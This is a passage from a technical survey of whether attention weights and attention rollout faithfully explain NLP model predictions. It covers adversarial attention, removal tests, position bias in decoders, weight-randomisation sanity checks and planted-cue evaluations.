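"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the tasks need attention by training a BiLSTM with equal attention on all positions. On IMdb, replacing learned attention with equal attention lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of detected cases that are correct with the share of true cases detected, only from 0.902 to 0.879. On the two news datasets, the difference was less than 0.01, so the paper excluded both from the debate over whether attention is explanation, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The paper excluded the hockey and baseball posts, one of the two news datasets, where the difference was 0.008, but kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews,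 where it was 0.009.

**Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting points and compared the attention weights. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely for records without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. Two models can reach the same output in different ways, so this variation is not evidence that attention weights are unfaithful. But it means that a heat map from one of these models describes that model and not the task.

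**Attention as a guide.** They then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier, which processes each word without seeing the others and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Arbitrary weights should not improve its predictions. The table gives the F1 scores of both models.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
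| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word classifier, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word classifier, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word classifier, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word classifier, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself. Weights from the adversary, a model trained to attend to different words, did much worse except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to skewed data and to an adversary whose weights differed less from the originals.

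These results are strong evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because weights that help a second model do not show what the first one relied on. The weights could also pass the BiLSTM's prediction to the simple classifier, because the BiLSTM computes each weight from hidden states that reflect the whole text. Similarly, the selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg studied could encode a decision in the positions of the highlighted words.

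**A trained adversary.** For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending to different words. It minimises

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

over the training set, where a larger λ pushes the attention further away. The adversary has to produce its weights with one attention layer that works for all texts, which rules out picking convenient weights for each text.

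For each dataset, the next table shows the setting that Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight and the smallest λ that raised the average divergence above 0.6. The change is the average difference in predicted probability between the adversary and the original model.

| Dataset | Divergence | F1 | Change | Divergence | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.051 |
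| Anaemia | 0.481 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.666 | 0.895 | 0.068 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.038 |
| IMDb | 0.405 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.022 |

Moving 58% of the attention weight to words that had none before gives a divergence of 0.4, and moving 89% gives 0.615. A model can therefore attend to almost entirely different words on IMDb and classify reviews as well as the original, but doing so on the diabetes dataset lowers the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690.

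Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that searching separately for each text considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several. However, the figures for IMDb and SST support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. When an adversary is trained only to imitate the original IMDb model's predictions (λ = 0), its predictions already differ from that model's by 0.011, so moving most of the attention adds only about another 0.01.

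The trained adversary is a different model from the original, and its attention may correctly describe its own computation. Training it therefore does not show whether the original model's attention is faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the original paper's correlation experiments convincing, and they agree that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement for anyone who wants to understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs. They also confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and say this should give pause to researchers who look to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a decision. Their defence of attention is strongest for people who want only a plausible rationale, and it offers little to an auditor who needs to know what a model relied on.

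### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the hidden states by importance, regardless of how those states relate to words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final classification step. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted reviewers' ratings, with five or ten classes.

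Removing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it did not, the two weights tended to be close. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision of the main models, which weigh whole sentences. This may be because several sentences in a text, such as a question about sports, can each be enough to identify the topic.

They then removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking the states by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight worked better than ranking them by the weights themselves. In every model whose encoder combines information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some models that attend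 to hundreds of words, the decision did not change until nearly all the attention weight had been removed.

The formula for the two-class model shows how a large weight can matter little. If m is the current logit, removing state i and rescaling the others changes it by

αᵢ(m − sᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

The effect of removing a state depends on its attention weight and on how far its logit sᵢ is from the average, m. If m is −2, removing a state with half the attention and a logit of −2 has no effect, while removing one with a tenth of the attention and a logit of −11 moves m from −2 to −1. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as a direct indication of how important its vector is. That is wrong in this example, and whether a weight indicates how important a word is is a separate question.

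Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder mixes words. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. When the encoder did no mixing, ranking the states by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results with the simple encoder.

Mohankumar and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states. They measured how closely the states of a text point in the same direction by averaging the cosine between each state and their mean. In ordinary LSTMs, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 tasks. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. When the states are similar, all their weighted averages are similar too, so shuffling the weights has little effect. But a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees,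 so the states are far from identical.

Penalising this similarity during training reduced the IMDb figure from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the weights then changed the output much more, and fewer removals were needed to flip the decision. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The penalty did not help on every task. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and accuracy on questions about CNN articles fell from 63% to 58%. Training with the penalty also produces a different model, so it cannot explain one already in use.

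### Why not use gradients?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question the use of attention to find which input words mattered most to a prediction. Finding those words is the main goal of the studies in the dispute, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, including gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out, are designed for that goal. They take account of the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the vectors have already mixed. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves, which take only one line of code to compute. The paper also mentions work in which researchers trained models to show misleading attention.

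This is a good argument against using attention by default, but it does not show that saliency methods are faithful. A method can account for the whole computation and still mislead, as gradient-times-input does when a function levels off. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular method, and they doubt that scores for single words can fully explain a deep network. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual attention heads do or helping people finish a task faster.

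### Disagreement between methods

Jain and Wallace's first premise treats agreement with other methods as a sign of faithfulness. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether those other methods agree among themselves. They compared five:

- integrated gradients
- Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer
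- Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT
- LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for partly masked copies of the text

The averages exclude comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version. The average τ among the five methods was 0.43 on a BiLSTM and 0.11 on the transformer DistilBERT. Attention rollout had an average τ of 0.17 with the five methods on DistilBERT. By the consistency premise, attention would therefore be the least suspect method on the transformer, and nearly every method would fail.

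Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test. It assumes that one of the methods is close to ideal, and nobody knows which one that would be. Several rankings may also be equally faithful, each capturing a different part of the model's behaviour. For example, integrated gradients and SHAP gave different results for the minimum function, though both were calculated correctly. Some of the low agreement on DistilBERT may also come from using the padding token as the baseline, which worked badly for integrated gradients on BERT.

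The method that agrees least with the others also varies. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares explanations of text summaries, that method was LIME, while attention and DeepLIFT agreed most, with a score of 0.75. This doesn't show that LIME was wrong, because the other methods could share an error.

Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that they are right. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients had a τ of 0.94 on IMDb with the BiLSTM, mainly because they are nearly the same calculation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, so developers can raise it at will. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement alone doesn't establish that.

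Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

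Disagreement with another method counts against a method when the other one directly measures what the user wants to know, as leave-one-out does for the effect of deleting a word. If someone reads a high attention weight as "the output would change without this word", a τ of 0.30 with leave-one-out is evidence that this reading is often wrong for the BiLSTM. Gradients only approximate that effect, so Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out correlations are stronger evidence against this reading than their gradient correlations. The leave-one-out results are not evidence against the weaker claim that the model used the word.

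### From one attention layer to many

The recurrent classifiers had one attention layer just before the output. Even the small DistilBERT has six layers with twelve attention heads each, so it computes 72 sets of weights for every position, and current language models compute far more. The correlations and F1 scores above are weak evidence about such models, but some of the reasons for those results still apply.

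Transformers need attention more than the recurrent models did. A BiLSTM moves information between words while reading, before attention plays any part. A transformer has no other way to do this. Neely and colleagues replaced the learned weights with uniform ones in both architectures and measured accuracy:

| Task | BiLSTM, uniform | BiLSTM, learned | DistilBERT, uniform | DistilBERT, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
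| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| Same question or not (Quora) | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.888 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (MNLI) | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.599 | 0.779 |

On MNLI, DistilBERT lost 18 percentage points without its learned attention, while the BiLSTM lost less than one. Some of DistilBERT's loss may have occurred because its other weights had already adapted to ordinary attention, which fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention is not a free-standing part of a model. On film reviews, even the transformer lost only about one point. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) had already warned that results on text classification, where attention hardly affects performance, might not extend to tasks such as translation. A model's weak response to different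 attention weights therefore partly reflects how easy the task is.

A transformer can depend heavily on its attention weights even if they are poor measures of each word's importance, because the vectors they combine can contain information from many words. Serrano and Smith found that attention became a worse guide to importance as the encoder mixed information more widely across words. Above the first layer, a transformer's attention always works on mixed vectors. Serrano and Smith did not test models with several heads or layers, so extending their finding to transformers is an inference from how attention works. Residual connections may reduce the problem, because they keep each word's own vector in the sum.

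Exclusivity also fails within a single head when the text is long. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors with, say, 128 coordinates. Keeping that sum the same, with weights that still add up to one, imposes 129 linear equations on the weights. With 1,000 words in view there are 1,000 weights, so infinitely many other sets of weights satisfy the equations. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so the sets close enough to the original are positive too. The rest of the model receives the same vector from the head, so the model's output doesn't change, however large that output is. How far the weights can move depends on the text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter could again object that the model would never compute these substitutes.

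The effect of replacing attention weights is also harder to interpret in a transformer. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing any hidden states, because only the classifier came afterwards. In a transformer, changing the weights in layer 3 alters the vectors that reach layer 4, and therefore the weights computed there. The researcher can let the later weights change, which measures the total effect of the change in layer 3, or hold them at their old values, which leaves out any effect that passes through later attention. The two results can differ, so anyone who claims that a transformer's prediction "does not depend on attention" has to specify which weights changed and which stayed fixed.

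## Tests of attention rollout in transformers

Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for the upper layers of a transformer, where attention works on vectors that already mix information from several words. They first tested it on a small six-layer model, whose raw attention weights differed between positions in the first couple of layers but were almost uniform above the third.

### The original tests

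The small model reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. To get reference scores, Abnar and Zuidema used a form of leave-one-out. They replaced one word at a time with a token for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows averages over 2,000 sentences and includes attention flow, their other method.

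| Scores computed up to layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout raised the final-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. But raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed, reached 0.69, so reading those weights would have worked almost as well on this task. When the reference scores were gradients, rollout's advantage in the final layer was smaller. It scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for raw attention in the same layer and 0.53 for raw attention in the first layer.

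The results were much weaker for DistilBERT on sentences from film reviews. The final-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. With only 100 sentences, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences between methods could be due to chance. Rollout may have worked better on the verb task because one noun usually determines a verb's number, while many words can affect the sentiment of a review.

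Rollout has no negative scores, so it can't show that a word counts against the model's prediction. In one sentence that begins "the article on" and ends in "large systems", the model correctly predicts a singular verb. Rollout gives high scores to both "article" and "systems", although the plural "systems" is a reason to predict a plural verb.

### What the weights leave out

Rollout assumes that a position contributes in proportion to its attention weight, but an attention head multiplies each vector by a learned matrix before weighting it. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first word then adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector, and finds that BERT often gives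 large weights to separator tokens whose transformed vectors are so short that they contribute little.

On long texts, many sets of attention weights can give a head the same output, and rollout could score the words differently for each set. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020), Brunner, Liu and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. Abnar and Zuidema suggest applying rollout to effective attention.

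Averaging the heads also loses information. If one head copies "not", another copies "good", and the next layer doesn't use the second head's output, the average still gives both words the same weight.

Rollout's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is also a guess. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) found that in BERT-like models, attention changes a position's vector less than researchers had assumed. If so, rollout would overstate how quickly information from different words mixes.

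Several methods track the vectors instead of the weights:

- ALTI (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) splits each attention layer's output into the parts that came from each position and scores a part by how close it is to the whole. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.
- Value zeroing (Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) sets one token's transformed vector to zero within a layer and measures how far the layer's outputs move, so it also captures the effect of the feed-forward network. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this takes many runs of the model.
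- DecompX (Modarressi and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input word and carries it through every layer, including an approximation of the feed-forward networks, up to the classifier's logits. Its scores therefore refer to a particular target. Modarressi and colleagues report that it beat earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, provide some evidence that the target matters. They took texts that transformers had classified, masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, and averaged the fall in predicted probability. They also tested a version of attention flow that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and keeps only positive values.

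| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Attention flow with gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Adding the gradients, which depend on the target, improved attention flow on all five datasets. Rollout came last of the 14 methods on every dataset except IMDb. Still, its rankings were not arbitrary. On AG News, masking the words it ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.249, compared with 0.117 for the words it ranked lowest.

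### Attention flow and the game behind it

Attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities, can be worked out by hand for the two-layer classifier of "not good", where rollout gave scores of (0.45, 0.55). From the answer's position, up to 0.25 can flow through "not" in the middle layer and up to 0.75 through "good". Of that flow, at most 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 can reach the input word "not", and at most 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 can reach "good". These maximums are the two words' scores when each flow is computed separately.

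Ethayarajh and Jurafsky instead compute one flow through the whole network and use its total as the payoff in their Shapley game. In the example, the maximum total is 1, but many flows reach it. "Not" can receive anything from 0.20 to 0.55, with the rest going to "good". Rollout's scores correspond to one of these maximum flows, because dividing the flow in proportion to the weights never exceeds a connection's capacity. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that there is often more than one maximum flow in practice, and concluded that the original scores are not well defined. They added a penalty that leaves only one solution.

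Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that these flows are Shapley values has another gap, because it assumes that blocking one word leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that flows from different words share limited capacity further along. If two words can each send 0.5 into a position that can pass on only 0.5, the second word adds nothing once the first is there. They instead compute a separate flow for each word and define the payoff of a set of words as the sum of its members' flows. They call the resulting match with Shapley values trivial. In the earlier example, the payoff for both words would be 1.35, although only 1 can leave the answer's position.

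Another version of the game uses the most flow that each set of words could receive. "Not" alone can receive 0.55, "good" alone 0.8 and both together 1, so the unique Shapley values are 0.375 and 0.625. The payoff is still the total flow, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say reflects the model's confidence. But when the flow starts only at the answer's position, the total is 1 for every input, so it cannot reflect confidence.

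Attention flow also takes far more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation for flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so doubling a text's length multiplies the computation for flow by 16.

### The pull towards the first token

In all these tests of rollout, each position could attend to the entire text. Most chatbots run on decoders, whose causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the mask would bias both their methods towards the first tokens.

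Two tokens are enough to show how large the bias is. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row of weights is (1, 0). Let the second divide its attention evenly, which gives (0.5, 0.5). Averaging with the identity matrix leaves the first row unchanged and turns the second into (0.25, 0.75). Each further layer multiplies the second token's score for itself by 0.75, so after L layers

score of the first token = 1 − 0.75^L

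With two tokens and even causal attention, the first token's rollout score at the last position is 0.25 after one layer, 0.97 after 12 and 0.9999 after 32. The score doesn't depend on the words, so after 12 layers the first word gets 0.97 in both "not good" and "good not". The score rises more slowly in longer texts, but with 1,000 tokens and even attention throughout, it still reaches about 0.97 after 32 layers. Giving the residual connection a share of 0.9 instead of 0.5 lowers the two-token score after 12 layers to 0.46, but it reaches 0.81 after 32.

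*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a more general version. Under a causal mask and without position encodings, every token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text's meaning. If each position can see only a limited window of earlier tokens, the context still converges, but more slowly.

The problem is worse in real models because they do not spread their attention evenly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) cites several studies in which early positions received very high attention even when irrelevant to the meaning. Xiao and colleagues (2023), who called such tokens attention sinks, explain that a head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier word is useful, so the model learns to put the surplus on tokens that every position can attend to.

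Suppose the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first in every layer, and the first token's transformed vector is zero. With the attention weights held fixed, nothing from the first token reaches the second, but rollout still gives the first token a score of 0.998 after 12 layers.

As a remedy, Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising by the receptive field (the positions a token can attend to), but they give no formula. One option is to divide each score by the score that even attention would produce. In the two-token example, both tokens then get 1 with even attention, and they get 1.03 and 0.07 with the sink, so this correction removes the effect of the mask but not the effect of the sink.

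Metzger and colleagues require attention flow to give all tokens the same score when all connections have the same capacity. Attention flow does not meet this requirement in a decoder with at least two layers, where the first of ten tokens can send its flow through ten connections and the last through only one. Dividing each token's flow by the number of connections available to it would meet the requirement but would not remove attention sinks.

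### When every position gets the same scores

Multiplying many matrices of this kind tends to make their rows more alike, and the drift towards the first token is a special case of this. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure how different the rows of the rollout matrix are using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows. It is 1 when at least two positions draw on entirely different inputs, and 0 when all positions have identical scores. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, so it tends to shrink with depth.

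In the two-token example, the coefficient is exactly 0.75^L. With a causal mask, the first token's row is always 1 followed by zeros, so if all the rows converge, they must converge to that row.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers without a causal mask to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0029 with nine and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. With 20 layers, rollout therefore gives practically the same scores whichever position it is used to explain.

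Much of this comes from rollout's formula rather than from anything the models learned. If all positions attended in the same way, averaging with the identity matrix would halve the coefficient in each layer, giving 0.125 after three layers and about 0.000001 after 20. The measured values are close to these.

Training did change the row that all positions came to share. The row was nearly uniform in untrained models, but in trained ones it gave some measurements more weight than others. On average, 50% to 78% of the six measurements that rollout ranked highest were also in the top six from an approximation of SHAP, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but the correlation across all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not a faithful attribution of the whole model. The models read tables instead of text,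 so the exact rate of decay may not carry over to language models.

### Rollout on decoders

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (*ATMAN*, 2023) tested rollout on GPT-J, a decoder with six billion parameters, using SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in accompanying passages. Rollout does not depend on the target, so they appended the correct answer to the prompt and used only the rows for the answer's tokens. Their own method, AtMan, reduces the pre-softmax attention scores that point to one token in every layer and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

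Precision was the share of the total score that fell on the labelled answer in the passage. Rollout scored 23.1%, integrated gradients 49.5%, gradient-times-input 51.7% and AtMan 73.7%. A passage averages 153 tokens and an answer 3.4, so equal scores for all tokens would give about 2%. Rollout scored well above that, but appending the answer may have helped it, since some attention heads attend to earlier copies of the current word.

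The labels mark where a person would find the answer, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction the test measures plausibility. GPT-J may also be able to answer some questions without the passage. Rollout's errors may not all come from the first token. In a similar test with images, which the model processes as a sequence of patches, rollout's scores were concentrated on the last two patches. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the causal mask is responsible there too, but the even-attention calculation would not have predicted high scores on those patches.

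GPT-J dates from 2021, and newer comparisons provide more evidence about attention-based scores in general than about rollout. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which tests models including Llama-3.1, reports that integrated gradients and attention-based methods often had low or negative scores on Soft-NS. This measure keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, sets the others to zero, and checks how closely the model's output matches the original. Soft-NS can't be negative as Huang and Chan define it, so the negative values must come from a different version.

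Huang and Chan also show that Soft-NS can favour methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more of the text. Rollout's scores sum to one, so using them directly as probabilities would keep one token on average, however long the text is. Rollout could then do badly even if it ranked the tokens perfectly. Huang and Chan therefore rescale each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best on the rescaled Soft-NS.

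## Tests with randomised weights and planted cues

Most of the comparisons so far had no correct answer to check against. Two kinds of experiment address this by specifying in advance a requirement that a correct score must meet. In a randomisation test, researchers randomise a model's weights to destroy what it has learned, then check whether the explanation changes. In a planted-cue test, they train a model to rely on a chosen word, then check whether the method ranks that word first.

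### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, begin with edge detectors, programs that trace the outlines in an image. An edge map can look like a good explanation of a classifier's answer, because the outline often belongs to the object the classifier names. But an edge detector involves no classifier at all, so a map's appearance doesn't show whether it depends on the model. They propose two tests:

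- Weight randomisation: replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and compare the map at each step with the original.
- Label randomisation: shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

On image classifiers, gradient maps changed in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were wrong. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomised.

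The results for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible. The scores' absolute values also still correlated with the originals, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The multiplication by the input explains this. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the gradient is the list of weights, so random weights give a map of pure noise. Gradient-times-input instead gives each pixel the score wᵢxᵢ. Black pixels score 0 and bright pixels tend to get large scores of either sign, so a map of only the sizes of the scores will resemble the image whatever the weights are.

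Adebayo and Gilmer's team had published first results in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which compared absolute scores only. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, argued that this choice produced the apparent insensitivity of IG. About 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they all score zero for every network. If a share p of the pixels scores zero in two maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, Spearman's correlation is

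3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

If signs are ignored, the rank correlation between two attribution maps that share only their black pixels is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave 0.42, so the input alone accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation went to zero. The sum of the integrated gradients scores also approached zero as they randomised the network, but a heat map scaled to its own largest and smallest values hides that.

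Adebayo and colleagues later reported the correlations both with and without signs, so the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. The warning about heat maps still holds, because someone who sees only the sizes of the scores can mistake the outline of a digit for evidence about the network.

We can tell without an experiment that attention rollout fails the first step of weight randomisation. Randomising the matrix that turns the final vector into logits changes the model's predictions but none of its attention weights, so rollout's scores stay exactly the same.

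### When a faithful map should stay the same

A map can be faithful even if it changes little when the model's weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may therefore respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The maps would then be similar because of the task, not the method.

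They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, the network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image could contain a digit and a geometric shape, and one network learned to name the digit while a second learned to identify the shape. On these tasks, the maps of trained networks looked clearly different from those of random networks, both for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. In the second task, the maps also highlighted the object that the network had been trained to identify.

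Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use. They covered only two methods and judged the maps by eye. Their argument also leaves a practical problem for the original tasks. If a method gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network, a developer can't use the map to find out what the network learned in training, even if both maps are correct.

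Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They prove that a common measure of similarity between images is lowest, on average, when two maps are statistically unrelated. So a method that returned new random numbers every time would get an excellent result, and a method with noisy scores gets a better result than an equally faithful one with smooth scores.

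Randomising from the top also leaves much of a network intact, which limits how far a faithful map can change:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, nothing above them can. A faithful score for that feature is zero both before and after randomisation.
- Random weights tend to preserve the influence of strongly active units. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a unit above is at most about 3%.
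- Residual connections carry information around a layer. When they randomised one layer of an image classifier with such connections, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation. In their own experiments, they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured the fall in the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. They admit that blurred images are partly implausible inputs, so these experiments don't establish the true ranking of the methods either.

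### The same test on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised the weights of a BERT model trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Once the top layer was random, the typical similarity between the old and new integrated gradients (IG) scores was close to zero, with or without the final multiplication by the input. In their image tests, IG with the multiplication had kept the picture's structure.

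They attribute the difference to how a word's score is calculated. A pixel's score is its brightness times a gradient, but a word's score is a sum of such products over hundreds of embedding coordinates, and positive and negative products cancel. If the gradient is random with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, a word with embedding x has a score with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the embedding. The embedding can then affect the scores only through its length, and embeddings have no equivalent of the black background in an image of a digit.

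Some of the contrast between images and text also comes from the measures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a measure of visual structure for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. Signed rank correlations for the images also fell to about zero at the first step. The text results come from a handful of sentences, and the researchers checked the pattern on only ten examples. These results are enough to show that IG on BERT depends on the trained weights, but this is a weak test because random numbers would also pass it.

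### Planting a cue

A planted cue gives a more demanding test, because it specifies which words should come first. Bastings and colleagues added two new tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary of a text classifier, and used them in three kinds of cue:

- Single token: #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
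- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They copied texts from three datasets, inserted a cue at random positions and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text said. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would learn not to react to one token alone.

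To verify that the models relied on the cue, they were tested on new texts that all contained one. Models trained with the cue got at least 99.7% of these right. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so the rest of the text was no help. On ordinary texts, the accuracy of the models trained with the cue fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so they had also learned the normal task.

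This check is weaker for a token in context. Every text in the cue test contains the context token, so a model that ignored that token and relied only on #0 or #1 would also classify every text correctly. The scattered tokens make the context token useful to the model, but the reported accuracies don't show whether the model uses it.

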